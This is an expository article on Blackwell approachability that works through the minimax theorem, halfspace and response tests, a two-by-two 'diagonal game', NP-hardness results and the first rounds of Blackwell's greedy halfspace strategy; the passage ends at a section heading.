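# Blackwell approachability: steering the average of vector payoffs into a target set

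## The repeated game with vector payoffs

Blackwell approachability is a theory of repeated two-player games whose payoffs are vectors in d-dimensional space. One player tries to steer the average payoff into a region fixed in advance, while the other is free to obstruct. David Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956) gives a geometric condition under which the steering player succeeds and a simple strategy for doing so.

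Vector payoffs arise when a decision has several consequences and there is no fixed way to weigh them against each other. Perchet (2018), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences*, treats each coordinate as a separate sub-objective. Approachability is best known for its uses in regret minimisation, where a decision-maker tries to do nearly as well as the best single choice in hindsight, and in calibration, where a forecaster's stated probabilities have to match observed frequencies. Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026), in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*, connected it to gradient equilibrium, a recent problem in online optimisation, by showing that any algorithm for one converts into an algorithm for the other.

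### The game and its average payoff

Telgarsky (2011), in *Blackwell Approachability and Minimax Theory*, writes the game as a tuple (X, Y, f, S). The player has a set of actions, say Top and Bottom, and the opponent has another, say Left and Right. In each round the player chooses a mixed action x, which assigns a probability to each of the player's actions, and the opponent chooses a mixed action y. X and Y are the sets of all mixed actions available to the player and the opponent. Mixing matters because an opponent can easily exploit a predictable player. Dantzig notes in *Constructive Proof of the Min-Max Theorem* (1956) that a player who always makes the same unmixed choice is at a disadvantage in most games.

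The function f maps the two mixed actions to the vector payoff f(x, y), a point in d-dimensional space. This payoff is an expected value, so it is linear in each player's mixed action. For example, if the player chooses Top with probability 0.3 and Bottom with probability 0.7, the payoff is 0.3 times the payoff from Top plus 0.7 times the payoff from Bottom. The payoffs are also bounded, meaning they all lie within some fixed distance of the origin. The target set S is closed by convention, so it includes its boundary. This loses no generality, since an average that comes arbitrarily close to a set with its boundary added also comes arbitrarily close to the original set.

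The two players choose at the same time, and both remember every earlier round. A strategy is a rule that takes the history so far and returns the next mixed action. After t rounds the average payoff is

φ_t = (1/t) · (f(x₁, y₁) + … + f(x_t, y_t)).

Round t + 1 moves the average payoff φ_t only 1/(t + 1) of the way towards the new payoff, so a single late round hardly changes it. The player wants φ_t to be near S, and the opponent wants to keep it away.

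In actual play, the players draw Top or Bottom, Left or Right, at random, so the realised payoff can differ from the expected one. Perchet develops the whole theory with drawn actions and states its guarantees in terms of probabilities. Telgarsky proved that the player can reach the same sets whether we use realised or expected payoffs, because the random differences average out over many rounds. Expected payoffs are therefore enough to work with.

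### One-number payoffs: the minimax theorem

Games with one-number payoffs came first, and they have a complete theory. Suppose f(x, y) is a single number that the player wants large and the opponent wants small. Émile Borel, an early student of such games, suspected that they might have no definite value even with mixed actions, as the survey chapter *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* recounts. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they do. His minimax theorem is the equation

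max over x of min over y of f(x, y) = min over y of max over x of f(x, y).

On the left, the player commits to a mixed action and the opponent responds knowing it. On the right, the opponent commits first and the player responds. Moving second can never hurt, so the right side is at least as large as the left. By the theorem, the two sides are equal, and their common value v is the value of the game.

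In a matching game, the player receives 1 for Top-Left or Bottom-Right and 0 otherwise. A player who commits first to a single action can guarantee only 0, since the opponent answers Top with Right and Bottom with Left. If the player instead chooses Top and Bottom with equal probability, the expected payoff is ½ whatever the opponent does. The opponent can likewise hold the player's expected payoff to ½ by choosing Left and Right with equal probability, so the value of the game is v = ½.

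The minimax theorem can be restated without "more" and "less", which have no obvious meaning for vectors, using two properties of a set. A set is forceable if the player has one mixed action that puts the expected payoff in it against every action of the opponent. It is response-satisfiable if, for each known mixed action of the opponent, the player has a reply that puts the expected payoff in it. Every forceable set is response-satisfiable, because the player can give the same reply every time. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010) observe in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* that, for scalar payoffs and sets of the form [c, ∞), the minimax theorem amounts to the converse, that every response-satisfiable set is forceable.

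If c ≤ v, the player's best mixed action guarantees an expected payoff of at least v, so it forces [c, ∞). If c > v, the opponent has a mixed action that keeps the expected payoff at or below v, whatever the player's reply. So the player can force [c, ∞) exactly when c ≤ v, and can reach it by replying to the opponent's mixed action under the same condition. In the matching game, the player can force [0.4, ∞) and [½, ∞), but cannot reach [0.6, ∞) against a competent opponent, even by moving second. The MIT lecture notes *Approachability in Two-Player Games* give a version of this argument.

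### Halfspaces, projections and support functions

The same reasoning extends to vector payoffs when the target is a halfspace, and most of the later theory uses elementary tools to reduce other targets to halfspaces.

The inner product of two points λ and z in the plane is ⟨λ, z⟩ = λ₁z₁ + λ₂z₂, with more terms of the same kind in higher dimensions. When λ has length 1, the inner product measures how far z reaches in the direction λ. A halfspace is the set of all z with ⟨λ, z⟩ ≤ c. In the plane, it is a line perpendicular to λ together with everything on one side of it. On the number line, the halfspaces are the intervals (−∞, c] and [c, ∞), so von Neumann's theorem is about halfspaces.

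For example, let D be the line segment from (0, 0) to (¼, ¼). The point (½, ½) lies further along the same line. Its projection onto D, written ψ, is the point of D nearest to it, here the endpoint (¼, ¼), at a distance of about 0.354. The line through ψ perpendicular to the segment from ψ to (½, ½) passes through (½, 0) and (0, ½). The halfspace below this line, z₁ + z₂ ≤ ½, contains all of D but not (½, ½). A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Every point has exactly one nearest point in a nonempty closed convex set, but it may have several in other sets. For instance, the origin is equally far from both points of the set {(1, 0), (0, 1)}.

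The support function σ_S(λ) is the largest value of ⟨λ, z⟩ over the points z of S. It is therefore the smallest c for which the halfspace ⟨λ, z⟩ ≤ c contains S, and the boundary of that halfspace touches S. For the segment D, it equals (λ₁ + λ₂)/4 when λ₁ + λ₂ is positive, with the maximum at the upper end, and 0 otherwise. In the direction (1, 1) this gives ½, the bound in the halfspace above. A closed convex set S is the intersection of the halfspaces ⟨λ, z⟩ ≤ σ_S(λ) over all λ.

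Halfspaces are easy targets because ⟨λ, f(x, y)⟩ is a scalar payoff, linear in each player's mixed action. The minimax theorem therefore applies, so every response-satisfiable halfspace is forceable in any number of dimensions.

### The diagonal game

For other targets the equivalence fails, as the two-by-two game below shows. Telgarsky uses this game as an example, and we can call it the "diagonal game".

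| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Bottom | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The player picks Top with probability p and the opponent picks Left with probability q. The first payoff coordinate is 1 on Top-Left and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 on Bottom-Right and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff is (pq, (1−p)(1−q)). Let the target be the line segment D = {(a, a): 0 ≤ a ≤ ¼}. The player wants the two coordinates to be equal and at most ¼.

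If the player knows q, the reply p = 1−q gives the payoff (q(1−q), q(1−q)). Its coordinates are equal and q(1−q) is never more than ¼, so the payoff lies in D. Against q = 0.3, for instance, the player chooses Top with probability 0.7 and gets (0.21, 0.21). D is therefore response-satisfiable. For each q, no other reply gives a payoff in D, because the coordinates differ by pq − (1−p)(1−q) = p + q − 1, which is zero only when p = 1−q. As q varies, these payoffs cover all of D, so no proper subset of D is response-satisfiable.

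Now suppose the player must commit to p first. As q runs from 0 to 1, the payoff moves along the straight segment from (0, 1−p) to (p, 0). To force D, the player would need the whole segment to lie in D, but it meets the diagonal at only one point, so no p forces D. For example, with p = ½ the segment runs from (0, ½) to (½, 0) and meets D only at (¼, ¼). An opponent who plays Left moves the payoff to (½, 0), about 0.354 from D.

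So the one-round analogue of the minimax theorem is false for vectors, even when the target is convex and the payoffs are as simple as these. D lies in both of the halfspaces z₁ ≤ z₂ and z₁ ≥ z₂, and the player can force either one. Since z₁ − z₂ = p + q − 1, forcing z₁ ≤ z₂ against every q requires p = 0 (pure Bottom), and forcing z₁ ≥ z₂ requires p = 1 (pure Top). The minimax theorem gives an action for each halfspace separately, but a player with one round needs a single action that works for all of them. Telgarsky describes the one-round problem as a game with a hidden third participant who sides with the opponent and picks the direction λ after seeing x and y.

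Over many rounds the player can use Top in some and Bottom in others. A natural first attempt is to assume the opponent will repeat their previous action and set p_t = 1 − q_{t−1}. The coordinates in round t then differ by q_t − q_{t−1}. When these differences are summed over the rounds, everything cancels except the first and last values of q, so the running totals of the two coordinates never differ by more than 1. The coordinates of the average after t rounds therefore differ by at most 1/t, and the average approaches the diagonal whatever the opponent does.

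The opponent can still choose where on the diagonal the average payoff ends up. If the opponent alternates between Left and Right, the imitating player alternates between Top and Bottom in step, the payoffs run (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), and the average tends to (½, ½). That point is well outside D. Telgarsky's target in this game is the longer diagonal, up to (½, ½), which the imitation rule reaches. Reaching D requires a strategy that also accounts for how far up the diagonal the average is. Such a strategy exists by Blackwell's theorem, which states that the average payoff can be made to approach any closed convex set that is response-satisfiable.

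In *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, a paper drawn from a doctoral thesis that Blackwell supervised, Katz studied a player who learns nothing about the opponent's choices. Katz proved that this player can bring the average payoff into a closed set only if the set is forceable, meaning that some mixed action keeps the expected payoff in the set whatever the opponent does. Such a player therefore gains nothing from repeating the diagonal game.

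### Approachable and excludable sets

The formal definition of success fixes the order in which things are chosen. A set S is approachable when

there is a strategy of the player such that, for every ε > 0, there is a time T such that, for every strategy of the opponent and every t ≥ T, the average φ_t lies within ε of S.

The definition fixes the strategy before ε, so the player must use one rule for all levels of precision. The guarantee must hold even against an opponent who has studied that rule and, in effect, knows x_t before choosing y_t. The waiting time T is also fixed before the opponent, so it may depend on ε but not on what the opponent does. The imitation rule meets this standard for the longer diagonal. It keeps the average payoff within 1/(√2·t) of that target after t rounds, so T = 71 works for ε = 0.01 against any opponent.

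A contrived example shows what goes wrong if T may depend on the opponent. Let the payoff be a single number, 0 or 1, chosen by the player, and let the target be {0}. The player chooses 0 until the opponent first plays Right. If that happens in round n, the player chooses 1 for the next n rounds and 0 from then on. Against each particular opponent the average tends to 0. But if the opponent first plays Right in round n, the average at round 2n is ½, and since n can be arbitrarily large, no single T works for all opponents. This strategy therefore does not approach the target, although always choosing 0 does.

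Abernethy and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues, omit the uniform T from the definition and require only that the distance tend to zero against each sequence of opponent actions. For closed convex targets, the two definitions give the same approachable sets, because Blackwell's strategy guarantees a bound on the distance that depends only on the number of rounds and the size of the payoffs. When "approachable" is used without qualification, the stricter reading is safer.

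In Perchet's formulation, a set S is excludable if, for some δ > 0, the opponent can approach the set of points at distance δ or more from S. In the diagonal game, the single point (0, 0) is excludable. If the opponent plays Left and Right with equal probability in every round, the payoff is (p/2, (1−p)/2), whose coordinates add up to ½ whatever p is. The coordinates of the average payoff then also add up to ½, so the average always stays at least √2/4 ≈ 0.354 from the origin. No set is both approachable and excludable, since φ_t would have to be both close to S and far from it.

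### Blackwell's question

When payoffs are single numbers, a player can ask how much a game guarantees. Abernethy and colleagues point out that "can we earn at least x?" has no meaning for vectors. Blackwell replaced that question with whether a player can guarantee that the payoff ends up in a given target set. A few years later, Katz stated the problem in close to its modern form, asking whether a player in a repeated game with vector payoffs can force the average payoff towards "a preassigned closed subset" of the possible averages, with probability approaching 1.

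Blackwell's title uses the word "analog" because he wanted to extend the minimax theorem's division of the intervals [c, ∞). If v is the value of the game, the player can secure the interval when c ≤ v, and the opponent can keep the payoff out of it when c > v. Blackwell looked for the same division with arbitrary sets in place of intervals and the long-run average in place of a single payoff. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, call the result a compromise between the two orders of play. The player has to move without knowing the opponent's current action, as when forcing a set, but can still reach on average any convex target that a player who knew that action could reach by replying to it.

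Every closed convex set is either approachable or excludable, which parallels von Neumann's minimax theorem. If S is not response-satisfiable, the opponent has a mixed action to which no reply gives an expected payoff in S, and can exclude S by repeating it. This can fail for other sets, and Blackwell gave a game with a target that is neither approachable nor excludable. Vieille's *Weak Approachability* later studied a weaker notion, under which every set is either weakly approachable or weakly excludable.

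## Checking whether a convex target can be approached

Whether a player can approach a closed convex set is a question about infinitely many rounds, but a condition on a single round is enough to answer it. Blackwell's theorem comes in two versions, each with its own test. For a nonempty closed convex set S the tests are:

- Halfspace test: every halfspace that contains S is forceable.
- Response test: S is response-satisfiable.

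A convex set S is approachable exactly when it passes the halfspace test, or equivalently the response test. Abernethy and colleagues note that the halfspace version is Blackwell's main theorem and the response version is essentially a corollary, but they prefer the response version because it looks more like the minimax theorem. In Katz's geometric form of the response version, S is approachable if and only if, for every mixed action of the opponent, S intersects the set of expected payoffs the player could obtain against that action.

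The halfspace test reduces to a comparison of two numbers. Fix a direction λ and consider the scalar game with payoff ⟨λ, f(x, y)⟩. The player wants this number to be small and the opponent wants it to be large, so the value of the game is

v(λ) = min over x of max over y of ⟨λ, f(x, y)⟩.

The player can force the halfspace ⟨λ, z⟩ ≤ c exactly when v(λ) ≤ c. Among the halfspaces with direction λ that contain S, the tightest has c = σ_S(λ), and an action that forces this one also forces all the looser ones. The halfspace test is therefore the condition

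v(λ) ≤ σ_S(λ) for every λ.

Doubling λ doubles both sides, so only the direction of λ matters. If S extends infinitely far in the direction λ, then σ_S(λ) is infinite and no halfspace with that direction contains S, so there is nothing to check for that λ.

### Why the two tests agree

A point lies in S exactly when it satisfies ⟨λ, z⟩ ≤ σ_S(λ) for every λ. Both tests therefore concern the same inequality,

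⟨λ, f(x, y)⟩ ≤ σ_S(λ),

and they differ only in what x may depend on. In the response test, x may depend on y but has to satisfy the inequality for every λ. In the halfspace test, x may depend on λ but has to satisfy it for every y. A third condition is weaker than both on its face, because it lets x depend on λ and y together: for every λ and every y, some x satisfies the inequality. We can call this the pairwise condition. Each test implies it immediately, so the tests agree if the pairwise condition implies each of them.

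The pairwise condition implies the halfspace test by the minimax theorem. For any fixed λ, the pairwise condition gives that the maximum over y of the minimum over x of ⟨λ, f(x, y)⟩ is at most σ_S(λ). The theorem lets us swap the minimum and maximum, so v(λ) is also at most σ_S(λ), and a single x keeps ⟨λ, f(x, y)⟩ within this bound for every y. The proof that the tests agree changes the order of the two players only in this step.

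The pairwise condition implies the response test. For a fixed y, let R(y) be the set of payoffs f(x, y) that the player can obtain against it. R(y) is convex, closed and bounded because f is linear in x. If R(y) did not meet S, the separating hyperplane theorem would give a direction λ with ⟨λ, f(x, y)⟩ > σ_S(λ) for every x, which contradicts the pairwise condition. So R(y) meets S.

The halfspace test thus implies the response test by a separating hyperplane argument alone, but the converse requires the minimax theorem. Telgarsky shows that the converse fails when the scalar games have no value. Suppose both players may use only pure actions in the matching game, and the player now wants the payoff, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, to be at most ½. A player who knows the opponent's action can always avoid a match, so the halfspace z ≤ ½ passes the response test. But if the player commits first,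 the opponent can always match. An opponent who knows the player's strategy can therefore match in every round and hold the average at 1, so the response test wrongly indicates that the halfspace can be approached.

Linear payoffs are sufficient for the theorem but not necessary. Perchet proves the response version for infinite action sets and nonlinear bounded payoffs. The two main assumptions are that the payoffs available against each y fill out a compact convex set, up to its boundary, and that the scalar game has a value in every direction where σ_S is finite. The two steps of the proof above use exactly these properties.

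### Why an approachable set must pass

A strategy that approaches S also approaches any set containing S, so if S is approachable, every halfspace containing S is too. We still need to show that an approachable halfspace is forceable.

Let H be the halfspace ⟨λ, z⟩ ≤ c, with λ of length 1. The MIT notes reduce the problem to scalar payoffs. The distance from the average payoff φ_t to H is max(⟨λ, φ_t⟩ − c, 0), and ⟨λ, φ_t⟩ is the average of the scalar payoffs ⟨λ, f(x, y)⟩ over the first t rounds. If H is not forceable, then the value v(λ) of the scalar game is greater than c. By the minimax theorem, the opponent has a mixed action y* with ⟨λ, f(x, y*)⟩ ≥ v(λ) for every x. An opponent who repeats y* keeps the average at least v(λ) − c away from H after every round. Since the bound holds in each round separately, remembering past rounds doesn't help the player. Repetition therefore lets a player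 reach more sets, but no additional halfspaces.

The proof that a set which passes is approachable rests on Blackwell's greedy halfspace strategy, which forces one suitably chosen halfspace in each round.

The theorem can hold even if the player does not observe everything. Katz considered a player who receives only a random signal after each round, whose distribution depends on both players' actions. If the distributions for different pairs of actions are linearly independent, the response test is still exact for closed convex sets. It is also exact for a player who sees all the opponent's past choices but none of their own.

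### The diagonal game passes

In the diagonal game, the segment D passes the response test because the player can reply to q with p = 1−q. D must therefore also pass the halfspace test, and checking this shows which halfspaces impose the strictest conditions.

For a direction λ = (λ₁, λ₂), the scalar payoff is λ₁pq + λ₂(1−p)(1−q). This equals λ₁p against Left and λ₂(1−p) against Right. The opponent picks whichever is larger, so the player chooses p to minimise the maximum.

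If λ₁ and λ₂ are both positive, the best choice makes the two numbers equal. This gives p = λ₂/(λ₁+λ₂) and

v(λ) = λ₁λ₂/(λ₁+λ₂).

If both are negative, the same formula holds and the value is negative. If the signs differ or either number is zero, the value is 0. For instance, when λ₁ is positive and λ₂ is negative, always playing Bottom keeps the scalar payoff at or below 0, and the opponent can keep it at or above 0 by playing Left.

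On the other side of the comparison, σ_D(λ) = max(0, (λ₁+λ₂)/4). This is never negative, so the test can fail only when both coordinates of λ are positive. There it requires

λ₁λ₂/(λ₁+λ₂) ≤ (λ₁+λ₂)/4.

Multiplying out gives 4λ₁λ₂ ≤ (λ₁+λ₂)², which is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The right side minus the left is (λ₁−λ₂)², so the inequality always holds, with equality only at λ₁ = λ₂, and D passes the check.

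The table gives the numbers for a few directions, along with the allowed bound if the target stops at (⅛, ⅛) instead.

| Direction λ | Value v(λ) | Best p | Bound σ, cap ¼ | Bound σ, cap ⅛ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.500 | ½ | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| (2, 1) | 0.667 | ⅓ | 0.750 | 0.375 |
| (4, 1) | 0.800 | ⅕ | 1.250 | 0.625 |
| (8, 1) | 0.889 | 1/9 | 2.250 | 1.125 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −0.500 | ½ | 0 | 0 |

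With the cap at ¼, only p = ½ forces the halfspace z₁ + z₂ ≤ ½ in direction (1, 1), while any p between ¼ and ⅜ works in direction (2, 1). No single p works for both directions, which is consistent with D being approachable but not forceable.

### A lower cap fails

Now let the target be the shorter segment from (0, 0) to (⅛, ⅛). At λ = (1, 1) the value of the scalar game is still ½, but the bound is now ¼. The player cannot force z₁ + z₂ ≤ ¼, so the shorter segment is not approachable.

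The opponent can exploit this by playing the even mix of Left and Right, which also excludes the point (0, 0). The coordinates of the average payoff then add up to ½, while those of any point in the target add up to at most ¼. The average payoff therefore stays at least √2/8 ≈ 0.177 from the target after every round, however the player varies p.

The shorter segment also fails the response test. The only candidate reply to q is p = 1−q, and its payoff lies in the segment only if q(1−q) ≤ ⅛, so the player has no suitable reply when q is between about 0.146 and 0.854.

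For each of these values of q, the halfspace test fails in a different direction. Against q, the player's possible payoffs lie on the segment from (0, 1−q) to (q, 0), which is perpendicular to λ = (1−q, q). In that direction v(λ) = q(1−q) and the bound is ⅛, so the halfspace test again requires q(1−q) ≤ ⅛. Whenever the opponent has a mix that the player cannot answer, the direction that separates the player's possible payoffs from the target gives a halfspace that the player cannot force.

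### Why checking the edges is not enough

A convex polygon is the intersection of finitely many halfspaces, one for each edge. Checking only those halfspaces is enough for some targets, but not all. It is enough for the full diagonal line z₁ = z₂, for example. The only halfspaces that contain this line have directions (1, −1) and (−1, 1), up to scale. The player can force their boundary cases, z₁ ≤ z₂ and z₁ ≥ z₂, by playing Bottom and Top respectively, so the line is approachable.

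The quadrant where both coordinates are at most 0 is not approachable, even though the player can force the halfspace at each of its two edges. Bottom forces z₁ ≤ 0 and Top forces z₂ ≤ 0. The halfspace z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0 also contains the quadrant and touches it at the corner, but the player cannot force this halfspace because the value in the direction (1, 1) is ½.

Hu and colleagues give an even simpler example of two goals that are approachable separately but not together. The payoff is the player's pair of probabilities (x₁, x₂), and the opponent has no influence on it. The player can make either coordinate 0 in every round, but the coordinates always add up to 1, so at least one average is ½ or more. A player with several goals therefore has to test the combined target in every direction, including directions that mix the goals.

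Every payoff f(x, y) lies in the convex hull of the game's payoffs, the smallest convex set that contains them all. By the response test, removing the part of S outside this hull therefore doesn't change whether S can be approached. Perchet proves the same for closed sets in general. In the diagonal game, the hull is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the part of the infinite diagonal line inside it is the segment from (0, 0) to (½, ½). The halfspace test requires many more checks for the segment than for the line, because the segment is bounded in every direction, but the result is the same.

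### Approachable or excludable

The argument for the shorter segment works for any closed convex set S that fails the response test. Suppose the opponent has a mixed action y₀ for which no reply puts the payoff in S. The set R(y₀) of available payoffs is closed and bounded and does not meet S, so it is some distance δ > 0 from S. If the opponent plays y₀ in every round, the average payoff is f(x̄, y₀), where x̄ is the average of the player's mixed actions. This payoff lies in R(y₀), so it is at least δ from S, and S is excludable.

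Every closed convex set is therefore either approachable or excludable. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) points out that the proof of Blackwell's theorem establishes this stronger conclusion. When the players draw their actions at random, the average can stray from R(y₀) in early rounds, but it converges to R(y₀) by the law of large numbers, as Perchet notes.

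The opponent can exclude a convex set without remembering past play and can even announce y₀ in advance, whereas the player usually has to react to the history, as in the diagonal game. The argument requires S to be convex. Otherwise, the payoff from each reply may lie in S while the average payoff lies outside it, so passing the response test no longer guarantees that S is approachable.

### How hard the check is

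Unlike in the diagonal game, the test is generally not easy, because there are infinitely many λ or y to check. Each individual comparison is easy, though. For a given λ, v(λ) is the value of a finite scalar game, which can be computed by a linear programme. Such a programme optimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, and good algorithms exist for solving it. If S is a polyhedron, a region with finitely many flat faces, another linear programme gives σ_S(λ). The response test is also easy for a given y.

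Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Approachability in repeated games*, proved that deciding whether a polyhedron is approachable is NP-hard, even when the target is the single point 0. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem in NP, including many scheduling, routing and logic problems for which none is known, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

The point 0 has σ = 0 in every direction. By the pairwise condition, the opponent can exclude it exactly when there are a direction λ and a mixed action y such that

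⟨λ, f(a, y)⟩ > 0 for every action a of the player.

These inequalities are linear in y when λ is known and linear in λ when y is known. When both are unknown, they contain products of the two, so a linear programme can search for either one but not for both at once.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that such products can encode 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3SAT is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. For a formula with n variables they build a game in which λ has two coordinates per variable, one for "true" and one for "false", and the opponent has two corresponding actions. Each action of the player supplies one inequality. Let θ be one third of the average, over all variables, of the sum of a variable's two coordinates. There are three kinds of inequality:

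- All the coordinates of λ are positive.
- For each variable, a weighted average of its two coordinates is below θ, with the opponent's probabilities as weights. At least one of the two coordinates is then below θ.
- For each clause, the three coordinates that match its terms add up to more than 3θ. At least one of them is then above θ.

Suppose λ and y satisfy all the inequalities. We call a variable true if its "true" coordinate is at least as large as its "false" coordinate. The smaller coordinate of each pair is below θ, so any coordinate above θ belongs to a term that is true under this assignment. Every clause has such a term, so the assignment satisfies the formula.

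Conversely, take an assignment that satisfies the formula. For each variable, set the coordinate for its assigned truth value to 10 and the other to 1, so that 3θ = 11. Every clause contains at least one true term, so its coordinates add up to at least 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. The opponent divides the probability equally among the variables and puts nine tenths of each variable's share on its smaller coordinate. The weighted average is then 1.9, which is below θ ≈ 3.67. The point 0 is therefore excludable exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

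For each variable, either the "true" or the "false" coordinate must be small, so n variables give 2ⁿ combinations. Each satisfying assignment corresponds to its own failing direction, so searching for a failing direction also means searching through assignments.

The problem stays NP-hard even when the target only sets a minimum for each coordinate, which is a common way to state several goals at once. Mannor and Tsitsiklis could not show that excludability itself is in NP, because a solution might need too many digits to write down efficiently. They also left open whether the exact problem becomes easy when the payoff dimension or either player's number of actions is fixed.

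#### Cases that stay easy

An approximate check is feasible when payoffs have few dimensions. Mannor and Tsitsiklis enlarge the target by a small margin ε₁ and by a larger margin ε₂. They test the set enlarged by ε₁ in a finite grid of directions, fine enough that the difference between the margins makes up for the directions it leaves out. If the test fails in some grid direction, that set is excludable. Otherwise, the set enlarged by ε₂ is approachable.

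For the diagonal segment with cap ⅛, the smallest enlargement that the player can approach is √2/8 ≈ 0.177. With margins of 0.05 and 0.1, the algorithm must report exclusion, and with 0.2 and 0.25 it must report approachability. With 0.1 and 0.25, both statements are true and it may return either. The running time is polynomial in the size of the game but exponential in the dimension d. Halving the gap between the margins multiplies the number of directions by roughly 2^d, or 4 in the plane and about a million in 20 dimensions.

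If the player sees the opponent's drawn action before choosing, checking the opponent's unmixed actions one by one is enough, and this takes polynomial time. In the diagonal game, such a player can answer Left with Bottom and Right with Top, and get (0, 0) every time. The single point (0, 0) is then approachable, although the opponent can exclude it when the players move simultaneously.

If the opponent instead sees the action the player draws, the problem is NP-complete in general, but an exact polynomial-time algorithm exists for any fixed payoff dimension. This opponent is stronger than one who knows only the probabilities. In the diagonal game, for example, the opponent can answer Top with Left and Bottom with Right, so the coordinates of the average always add up to 1. The coordinates of any point in D add up to at most ½, so the opponent can exclude D even with its cap at ¼.

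Many applications need no search, because a formula for the reply shows that the response test holds for every y, as p = 1−q does for D.

#### Playing without checking

A player can run Blackwell's strategy for a convex target without first checking whether the target is approachable, which is much harder. According to Perchet, each round of the strategy takes one projection and one linear programme. If the strategy ever requires a halfspace that the player cannot force, the target is not approachable. A run in which this never happens does not show that the target is approachable, since a different opponent might have led the average to a point where the strategy requires such a halfspace. *Approachability in unknown games* (2014) makes a similar point about its own algorithms, which adapt to the opponent's actual sequence of actions but do not certify that a given set is approachable against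 all sequences.

Even playing can be hard when the action sets are complicated. *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (2025) considers games in which each action is a solution to an NP-hard optimisation problem, so finding a good action for even a single halfspace may be intractable. A target can then be approachable in principle while no known polynomial-time strategy approaches it. The paper gives a weaker guarantee for a scaled version of the target, where the scaling factor depends on how well the available algorithms approximate the two players' optimisation problems.

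## Playing the greedy halfspace strategy

A player who faces an approachable convex set S can force every halfspace that contains S. Blackwell's strategy uses this ability once per round, choosing the halfspace according to where the average payoff currently is. In round 1 there is no average yet, so the player may do anything. After each round t, the player takes these steps:

1. Update the average payoff: φ_t = φ_{t−1} + (f(x_t, y_t) − φ_{t−1})/t.
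2. If φ_t lies in S, play anything in round t + 1.
3. Otherwise, find the projection ψ_t of φ_t onto S and set λ_t = φ_t − ψ_t.
4. Play a mixed action x with ⟨λ_t, f(x, y) − ψ_t⟩ ≤ 0 for every y.

The inequality in step 4 keeps the next payoff in the halfspace H_t = {z : ⟨λ_t, z⟩ ≤ ⟨λ_t, ψ_t⟩}. When φ_t is outside S, the boundary of H_t passes through ψ_t at a right angle to the line from ψ_t to φ_t, and φ_t lies outside H_t. Kroer (2020), in *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching*, treats the cases inside and outside the target separately. Step 2 is a special case of step 4, though, because λ_t is zero when φ_t is in S, and every action then satisfies the inequality.

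### Finding the action

Step 4 is a matrix game with one-number payoffs. For each unmixed action a of the player and b of the opponent, let

M(a, b) = ⟨λ_t, f(a, b) − ψ_t⟩.

The player wants a mix of the rows whose worst column is as small as possible. If x_a is the probability of action a, the linear programme is

minimise w
subject to Σ_a x_a M(a, b) ≤ w for every b,
Σ_a x_a = 1, and x_a ≥ 0 for every a.

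We only need to list the opponent's pure actions, since a mixed action just averages the columns. A game with 10 actions for the player and 20 for the opponent gives 11 unknowns and 21 constraints, not counting the sign constraints. The dimension of the payoffs matters only for the projection and for computing M.

For a convex target, the smallest w equals v(λ_t) − σ_S(λ_t), which the halfspace test requires to be at most 0. Any x with w ≤ 0 is enough, so the player can stop the calculation after finding one. In the same journal issue as Blackwell's paper, Dantzig adapted the simplex method for linear programmes to construct optimal mixed actions for both players of matrix games like this one.

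### The first rounds of the diagonal game

In the diagonal game with target D, the projection has a closed form. The point of D nearest to an average (φ₁, φ₂) is (m, m), where m is the smaller of (φ₁ + φ₂)/2 and ¼.

Suppose the first round is Top-Left, so that the average is (1, 0). The projection is (¼, ¼), at a distance of 0.79, and λ = (¾, −¼). Subtracting ⟨λ, ψ⟩ = ⅛ from each ⟨λ, f(a, b)⟩ gives the matrix M:

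| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5/8 | −1/8 |
| Bottom | −1/8 | −3/8 |

Both entries in the Bottom row are negative, so Bottom forces the halfspace. Playing Top with any probability p up to 1/6 also forces it, but the linear programme returns p = 0, with w = −⅛.

If the opponent plays Left again, the payoff is (0, 0) and the average becomes (½, 0). The projection is still (¼, ¼), now at a distance of 0.35, and λ = (¼, −¼). The halfspace is z₁ ≤ z₂, which only Bottom forces. If the opponent then switches to Right, the payoff is (0, 1), the average becomes (⅓, ⅓), and the distance falls to 0.12. The halfspace is now z₁ + z₂ ≤ ½, which the player can force only with p = ½. In three rounds the player has moved from a pure action to an even mix without making any guess about the opponent.

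In the fourth round the distance rises slightly. Against p = ½, Left gives the expected payoff (½, 0) and Right gives (0, ½). The average moves to (0.375, 0.25) or (0.25, 0.375), both 0.125 from D. Both payoffs lie on the boundary of the halfspace, but 0.35 to the side of ψ. Forcing the right halfspace therefore does not guarantee that the distance falls in every round.

| After round | Payoff | Average | Distance from D | p that force the next halfspace |
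|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.791 | 0 to 1/6 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (½, 0) | 0.354 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (⅓, ⅓) | 0.118 | ½ |
| 4, if Left | (½, 0) | (0.375, 0.25) | 0.125 | 0 to ¼ |

The linear programme often returns an uneven mix. For example, at an average of (0.5, 0.3), λ = (0.25, 0.05) and ⟨λ, ψ⟩ = 0.075. The scalar payoff ⟨λ, f⟩ is 0.25p against Left and 0.05(1 − p) against Right. Both are about 0.042 at p = 1/6, so w ≈ −0.033. Every p from 0 to 0.3 satisfies step 4, and p = 1/6 does so by the widest margin.

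The strategy also works against the opponent who defeated the imitation rule by alternating between Left and Right. If play again starts from Top-Left, the average payoff is 0.13 from D after 10 rounds and about 0.04 after 100.

### Why the halfspace touches the target at the projection

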